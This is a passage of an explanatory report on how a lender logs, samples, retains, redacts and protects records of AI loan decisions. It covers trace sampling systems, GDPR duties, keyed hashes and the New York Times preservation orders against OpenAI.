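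Mint, a tracing system from Huang and colleagues, keeps some information about every request. It splits traces into patterns that many traces share and values that differ between them. It stores each pattern once and keeps the exact values only for sampled traces. On average, this reduced storage to 2.7% and network traffic to 4.2% of what full tracing would need.

Before Mint, Alibaba combined head and tail sampling, and 27.17% of engineers' searches for particular traces failed because the system had discarded those traces. In one case, analysts needed traces from four days earlier that nobody could have known to keep. In a 14-day test, Mint returned at least an approximate trace for every search. Keeping ordinary traces also helped with diagnosis, because some methods find faults by comparing faulty requests with normal ones. On two test systems with planted faults, the average accuracy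 of three such methods rose from 25% to 50%.

An approximate trace would not settle the electrician's complaint. For unsampled requests, Mint replaces variable text with a placeholder and numbers with ranges. At its default precision, each range ends at three times its starting value, so Mint would store 14 months of trading as more than 9 and up to 27 months. The one-year and two-year limits both fall within that range, so an investigator couldn't tell whether the electrician met either. Mint keeps exact values for outliers, suspicious words and rare sequences of steps, but application 4417 probably had none of these.

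Newer samplers have similar limits. *Gleaner* (2026) reports that 24.3% of the execution paths in a railway-ticket benchmark accounted for 82.3% of the traces, so a random sample mostly contains repeats. Favouring rare paths would avoid this, but it wouldn't pick out the lender's incorrect declines, which follow the same path as the correct ones. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) describes a tool that analyses a program's code to decide which spans to keep within each trace, but analysing the code wouldn't show that one passage in Tuesday's search was out of date.

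### Waiting for the log or risking its loss

With synchronous logging, a request waits until its log entry is saved. With asynchronous logging, the request continues immediately and the software saves the entry later. Dapper logs asynchronously and combines many entries into each disk write. Half of the data reached its central storage within 15 seconds, but the slowest 2% could sometimes take many hours.

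A crash can destroy entries that haven't been saved yet. If software saves its entries every five seconds, a crash would usually destroy at most one of the lender's entries, while a service with 10,000 requests a second could lose 50,000. In the 2022 preprint of *The Benefit of Hindsight*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues point out that existing tracing tools hold unsent data in the application's own memory and lose it when the application crashes. Their system, Hindsight, keeps the data in memory managed by a separate program, so the data survives an application crash but not a hardware failure.

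Synchronous logging would hardly affect the lender. Shaw's system, which works this way, nearly always responded within half a second, and the lender's applications already wait minutes for an underwriter. The delay would matter more for an agent, since half a second at each of 100 steps would add 50 seconds to its run.

The lender can combine the two methods. Its software could save a short entry with the recommendation and the hashes before showing anything to the underwriter, then upload the full texts in the background. Before the afternoon mailing, it would check that the texts had arrived and hold any letter with an incomplete record. An agent's payment usually takes effect immediately, so it should wait until the full record is saved.

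### Grading, human review and maintenance

Reading the records costs much more than storing them. If a model graded all 10,000 decisions each day, it would process 65 million tokens a day. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, this would cost about $24,000 a year, while storing the records as they accumulate over the year costs less than $300. If people spent 10 minutes on each decision, the lender would need more than 200 full-time reviewers. Even a 1% sample would require 17 hours of reviewer time a day.

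The lender should therefore have people and models read only a sample of the records, but it doesn't necessarily have to limit what it stores to a sample. If it keeps every record, it can also change the sample later. After the electrician's complaint, for example, it could draw the records of 500 self-employed applicants from the week of the index rebuild.

*Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) proposes a policy along these lines for software that starts some of an agent's steps early. The software keeps every decision entry, each under 1 KB, for 30 days. It keeps daily summaries and 1% of the entries indefinitely, and people or models grade cases from that 1%. The policy suits debugging and long-term statistics. It would not have helped the electrician, because the software would probably have deleted the entry three months before the complaint.

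Maintenance also costs more than disk space. Field names change, as OpenTelemetry's did in version 1.37, and a new form or tool may need new fields. If keeping the logs up to date takes an engineer two days a month at $800 a day, it costs $19,200 a year. Mint has a similar cost because developers have to rebuild its patterns when the system changes.

Google limited this work by putting Dapper's code into a few shared libraries, so most teams did not have to change their programs, but 73 applications still needed some manual work. Some teams turned tracing off because they worried about its overhead, so Dapper's staff checked for such changes from time to time. In every case up to that point, the measured overhead was immaterial and tracing resumed. The lender needs similar checks, because a disabled log is easy to overlook until somebody complains.

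### Deciding which decisions to record in full

The lender makes only one model call per application, so it can log everything. An organisation with far more traffic, or with agents that take many screenshots, may have to record consequential decisions in full and sample the rest. It then needs a rule that software can apply to each output to identify the consequential ones.

Four cases show how such rules can fail. The first is application 4417, and the second is an approved loan that the borrower can't repay. In the third, an agent misreads a bank statement, and a later step declines the applicant because of the agent's summary. In the fourth, an assistant on the lender's website tells a business owner that 14 months of trading is too short, and the owner never applies.

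| Keep a full record of | Application 4417 | Bad approval | Faulty summary | Discouraged owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every decline | Yes | No | No | No |
| Every loan of $15,000 or more | Yes | Only if large | No | No |
| Every output that reaches a customer or changes an account | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same, plus everything the output relied on | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A rule based on declines misses any harm done by other decisions. A rule based on the amount misses small loans, which can matter a great deal to the people who need them. The third rule depends on what an output does, which software can usually identify from the tool involved, such as the mailing or payment system. The fourth rule also requires links between steps, so that the software can trace a decline back to the summary.

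Word suggestions for staff are better suited to sampling. A million suggestions a day, at 26 KB each, would produce 9.5 TB of records a year, which would cost about $4,400 a month to store. A 1% sample would be enough to measure their quality. If an employee used a suggestion in a letter to an applicant, the fourth rule would also require keeping its record.

Some outputs can't be identified as consequential until later. Suppose an underwriter asks the model to explain the trading rule, gets the two-year version and relies on it from memory in other cases. The software doesn't link that answer to the applications the underwriter later declines. The lender can therefore keep every record in full for a fixed period before reducing the seemingly minor ones to a sample. The period should be long enough for most complaints and loan defaults to appear. Thirty days would be too short to cover the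 electrician's complaint, but six months would be enough and would match the AI Act's minimum retention period for logs.

A complaint, a default or a newly found fault should also stop the deletion of related records. In Hindsight, a single trigger can similarly save a group of requests, such as the ten before a delay. The lender could keep every record that contains the hash 71ad…. *UniSage* (2025) describes a sampler that looks for anomalies and their causes before choosing what to keep, because a record's value may become clear only after diagnosis. The sampler can still miss a fault that its analysis doesn't recognise.

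When the lender deletes a full record, it can keep a short entry with the application number, the time, the recommendation and the hashes of the configuration and policy passages. At 1 KB each, 10,000 such entries a day take up less than 4 GB a year. If the policy passages were still in storage, a short entry would have been enough to reveal the retired rule behind application 4417. It would not contain the model's exact words or the details the software inserted into the prompt.

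The rule will sometimes misclassify a decision. If it wrongly treated 2% of the lender's 10,000 daily decisions as minor, and the software kept 1% of minor records, the lender would lose the full records of about 198 consequential decisions a day. Software should therefore keep the full record of any decision it can't classify.

Letting an AI agent choose which traces to delete adds another source of error. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes an agent that recommends and carries out policies for deleting traces. The agent solved 22 of 30 test scenarios. A lender using such an agent should delay deletion so that a person can reverse a bad choice.

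*Enabling Multi-Dimensional Distributed Trace Comparison with Contrast* points out that sampling systems also typically discard the reason for keeping a trace. The lender should store the reason, the version of the rule and the sampling rate in the short entry. If an engineer later found a mistake in the rule, the lender could work out which decisions the rule had misclassified and restore any records not yet deleted.

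## Privacy and legal exposure of complete logs

A record complete enough to explain application 4417 also contains information that few people should see. The assembled context includes the electrician's name, income and bank details, along with parts of a credit policy that competitors would like to read. If an agent handles the application, its tool calls may also contain passwords for other systems. Leaving all this out could make the decision impossible to reconstruct, but once it is stored, a thief could steal it, an employee could browse it and an opponent could demand it in court.

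Passwords are easy to leave out of logs, because no investigator needs a working password to understand an AI system's decision. Ireland's data protection regulator fined Meta €91 million in 2024 for storing some users' passwords unencrypted on internal systems. Other sensitive details are harder to separate from the evidence. A loan applicant's bank statement shows whether they can afford the loan, but it may also show payments to a clinic, a church or a trade union.

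### What the GDPR requires of a log

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the lender if it offers loans to people in France. It covers every record that the lender can link to a person, so deleting the name from a record doesn't exempt it if the lender can still find the name through the application number.

| Rule | What it requires | Effect on the loan log |
|---|---|---|
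| Purpose limitation | State why the data is needed, and do not reuse it for an incompatible purpose | The lender can't simply turn records kept for complaints into marketing lists |
| Minimisation | Hold only what the purpose requires | An analyst who compares decline rates needs the employment status but not the name |
| Storage limitation | Keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires | Every field needs an expiry date |
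| Access | Give people a copy of their data, normally within a month | The lender has to be able to find every prompt that mentions the electrician |
| Erasure | Delete data on request in certain cases | The lender has to be able to delete one person's data without damaging the rest of the log |

The first rule conflicts with observability, which is valuable because it lets people answer questions that nobody foresaw. "Investigating complaints and faults in loan decisions" is probably a specific purpose, even though the lender can't predict the individual faults. Keeping logs because they may be useful one day is not specific enough.

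A legal duty to keep a record overrides a request to erase it, but only for the data the duty covers. The AI Act does not require the full text of every prompt, so the lender needs another justification for keeping that text, such as its interest in correcting wrong decisions, and has to weigh that interest against the applicant's. The GDPR also lets a company refuse to erase data it needs for legal claims. If the electrician asked for erasure two months after being declined, the lender could probably keep the decision record, but it would have to delete a copy that an engineer had saved to test new prompts.

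In Europe, a legal obligation can justify keeping personal data only if it comes from EU or member-state law. A lender can't cite an American record-keeping rule as the legal obligation that justifies keeping a French applicant's data.

Requests for access can also expose trade secrets. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of a woman in Austria who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. If a company considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it must show that part to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

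### Redaction before storage

Redaction software searches text for personal details and replaces them with labels such as "[NAME]" before saving it. Fixed patterns work well for finding card numbers and email addresses, but finding names and places usually requires a model.

De-identification software misses some details. Dernoncourt, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *De-identification of Patient Notes with Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested a model on two sets of hospital notes. It missed about 2.6% of the identifying words in one set and 0.75% in the other. Newer models may do better, but even a low miss rate can affect many records. If a loan record contains 30 identifying words and the software misses each with a probability of 0.75%, independently of the others, about 20% of records (1 − 0.9925³⁰) will still contain at least one, or about 2,000 of the lender's records a day.

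Redacting every name in a log may not hide who a person is. In a small town, "self-employed electrician, 14 months of trading, wants a van" might describe only one resident.

Redaction can also remove evidence. A tool that masked every number in application 4417 would delete "14 months" and "two years", and the investigator could no longer see the mistake. The loss is permanent if the lender has no other copy. Redaction therefore suits the copies that engineers and analysts use, while the lender keeps the original under stricter protection.

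### Keyed hashes and destroyed keys

Shah and Kathrotia recommend storing identifiers in an agent's audit records as keyed hashes and keeping the full text in a separate store that is encrypted or has restricted access. An ordinary hash gives little protection to a short number. There are at most a billion nine-digit tax numbers, so a computer that calculates ten million hashes a second could try them all in 100 seconds. A keyed hash combines the identifier with a secret key, so someone who steals the records can't run this search without also having the key.

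The same number always produces the same keyed hash, so an analyst can count repeat applications without knowing who made them. However, anyone who can identify one of those applications can also recognise the others. The hashes are still personal data under the GDPR as long as the lender can connect them to people.

For the full text, the lender can give each applicant a separate encryption key. Its hash chain then covers only the encrypted text:

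hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ SHA-256(cᵢ)),

where cᵢ is the encrypted text of entry i. When the lender destroys the electrician's key, neither cᵢ nor any hash changes, so the chain still passes its checks. An auditor can confirm that an entry existed at that point and that nobody altered it, but can no longer read it.

The lender can also delete the encrypted text from the live store, because the chain needs only its hash. Destroying the key is most useful for copies that are hard to reach, such as those in backups and in archives that don't allow deletion. France's data protection regulator wrote in 2018 that, on a blockchain, such methods come close to the effect of erasure, but it left open whether they are fully equivalent to it.

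This can fail in several ways:

- A backup of the key store still contains the key.
- A search index or an engineer's spreadsheet contains an unencrypted copy.
- The log also contains an ordinary hash of the original text. If the text is only "Approve" or "Decline", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches.
- One record concerns two people, such as joint applicants, and a single key can't erase only one of them.

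Shah and Kathrotia want the lender to keep any part of a conversation that feeds an agent's memory for as long as that memory lasts, so that investigators can trace the memory to its source. A lender that erases the conversation should therefore also delete the memories that came from it. Otherwise the agent could still use the electrician's income after the lender had destroyed the record of where the figure came from.

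### Who at the lender can read what

An invented schedule for a declined application could look like this:

| Part of the record | Storage | Who can read it | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords and access tokens | None; software removes them first | Nobody | Never stored |
| Name, address and bank details | Encrypted with the applicant's key | The underwriter until the decision, then investigators | 12 months |
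| Full prompt and model's answer | Encrypted with the applicant's key | Investigators | 12 months |
| Policy passages | Shared store | Underwriters, engineers and investigators | 12 months after last use |
| Underwriter's name | Code in the log, with the list of names kept separately | Investigators | 12 months |
| Amount, employment status and recommendation | Table with a keyed hash as the application number | Monitoring analysts | 24 months, then only totals |
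| Versions, times and hashes | Hash chain | Engineers and auditors | Six years |

The 12-month retention period matches the one in Regulation B, an American rule that requires lenders to keep the information they used to evaluate a business loan application. An analyst who notices a suspicious decline can send its keyed hash to an investigator, who looks up the applicant. This takes longer than opening the record directly, but the analyst never learns who the applicant is.

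The lender should also log each time somebody opens an encrypted record, with the person's name and reason. Access rules alone wouldn't stop an investigator from looking up a neighbour, but the access log could reveal it. The EU's Court of Justice considered such a log in 2023, after a customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S asked which employees had looked at his data. It ruled that customers may learn when and why staff consulted their data. They can usually learn the employees' names only if they need them to exercise their rights, and the employees' interests must also be weighed. The access log therefore also contains personal data and needs its own expiry date.

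### The New York Times case against OpenAI

A lawsuit can override a deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models, and other publishers joined later. One question was how often ChatGPT reproduced those articles in its answers. Chat logs could help answer it, but OpenAI was deleting some of them, including chats that users had asked it to delete.

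On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete. This included data that users had asked OpenAI to delete or had a legal right to have erased, according to *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan). OpenAI objected that the order disregarded users' privacy, and that the few conversations it destroyed could not matter much because it already kept tens of billions. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (Bloomberg Law, 2025). If so, the surviving chats would not be representative, even if there were tens of billions of them.

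OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement the court approved in October. OpenAI had to retain the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving data from certain listed accounts.

The publishers also asked to read a sample of 120 million conversations, then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million, drawn from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI later offered to search the sample and hand over only conversations involving the publishers. Wang rejected the offer in November 2025 and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein affirmed her orders in January 2026 and rejected the privacy objection. He considered the users' privacy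 interest weaker than in an earlier wiretap case because they had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI. Authors suing OpenAI in a related case obtained an order for the same logs, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025).

OpenAI's first delivery, in December 2025, showed that redaction can also remove too much. An AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions in about 15.4 million logs, an average of over 1,200 per log. Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a less redacted version in January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

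In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that the company deleted billions of conversations, some after the preservation order. They also allege that OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the sample, partly because it had deleted conversations already selected. OpenAI rejects the accusations. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) quotes the company as calling the motion an "end run around proving their case".

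OpenAI has used the sample in its defence. Its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, and the publishers' experts calculated similarly low rates. The conversations that were replaced are missing, so nobody can check whether they would change this figure. If two million missing conversations had contained reproductions at ten times the rate of the others, the count would have been about 46 instead of 24, which is still only one in about 440,000 conversations.

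Both sides asked for judgment without a trial in September 2026. The publishers held back their claims against OpenAI about ChatGPT's answers until the court had decided on penalties. Stein then gave them until 25 November to file those claims and gave OpenAI until 11 December to respond, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that tracks AI copyright cases. In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the September motions, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

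### What a zero-retention contract leaves to the deployer

Under a zero-retention contract, a provider agrees not to store a customer's prompts and answers after responding. OpenAI said in June 2025 that the preservation order covered business API customers, except those with such a contract. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the later sample of 20 million logs did not affect API customers.

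The contract protects the electrician's data at the provider, but it leaves the lender with the only copy. If the lender's software crashes before saving the answer, nobody can recover it. The lender also can't check its log against the provider's records unless the provider agrees to keep keyed hashes of each request and answer, which would not reveal the electrician's details.

Even without such a contract, the provider may not keep its copy of the logs. News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI destroyed virtually all of its API logs. They also report that OpenAI says it does not control its enterprise customers' logs.

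A zero-retention contract with the model's provider does not reduce the lender's own duties to keep records, and it does not cover other companies that receive the same text. If the lender sends full traces to a monitoring vendor, that vendor may keep the prompt for months after the model's provider has discarded it. The lender needs to check the retention terms of every company that receives the text.

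### Whether fuller logs increase liability

A complete log would help the electrician prove that the lender made a mistake. It would show the retired passage, the 51-second review and the other people the fault affected. It could also contain an alert that nobody read, which would make it harder for the lender to argue that it could not have known. In American lawsuits, each side can demand the other's relevant records, so a company may have to hand over logs it made for its own use.

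The news organizations suing OpenAI say it had assembled a set of 78 million de-identified conversations for internal tests, which they regard as proof that it could search its logs all along. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing copyrighted text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Companies that only use AI face similar demands. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI accuses the Times of deleting evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models.

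Having no log can be worse for a company than having a complete one. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act if a company failed to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information for a lawsuit and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures to repair that harm. If the company intended to deprive the other side of the information, the court can presume that the information was unfavourable to the company, or tell the jury to do so.

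Under the rule, a company's duty to preserve information begins when it knows, or should know, that the information may be relevant to a lawsuit. A company that deleted records on a routine schedule before then, or never created them, has not broken the rule. Other rules are stricter. A lender that discarded its records of the basis for a business loan decision after three months would violate Regulation B whether or not anybody sued.

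A new EU directive on product liability applies to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The directive covers injuries and damage to property or data, so it could apply if an AI system gave a hospital the wrong dose, but not if it wrongly declined a loan.

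Deleting the log would do little to hide the lender's mistake. The electrician already has the decline letter and can prove 14 months of trading, which is enough to show that the decision contradicted the lender's policy. Without the log, the lender could not show that a faulty index rebuild caused the mistake or that it had found everyone affected. It might struggle to rebut a claim that it routinely discriminates against self-employed people.

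Deletion is easier to justify for material that doesn't help explain a decision, such as duplicate prompts and old test copies. The lender should set the schedule before any dispute and follow it consistently, because a deletion that starts after a complaint looks like concealment. It also needs a way to suspend deletion for particular records. Maatman and colleagues recommend controls that can pause deletion by user, region or product. When the electrician complains after four months, the lender can keep the key to application 4417 while the keys to unrelated applications expire on schedule.
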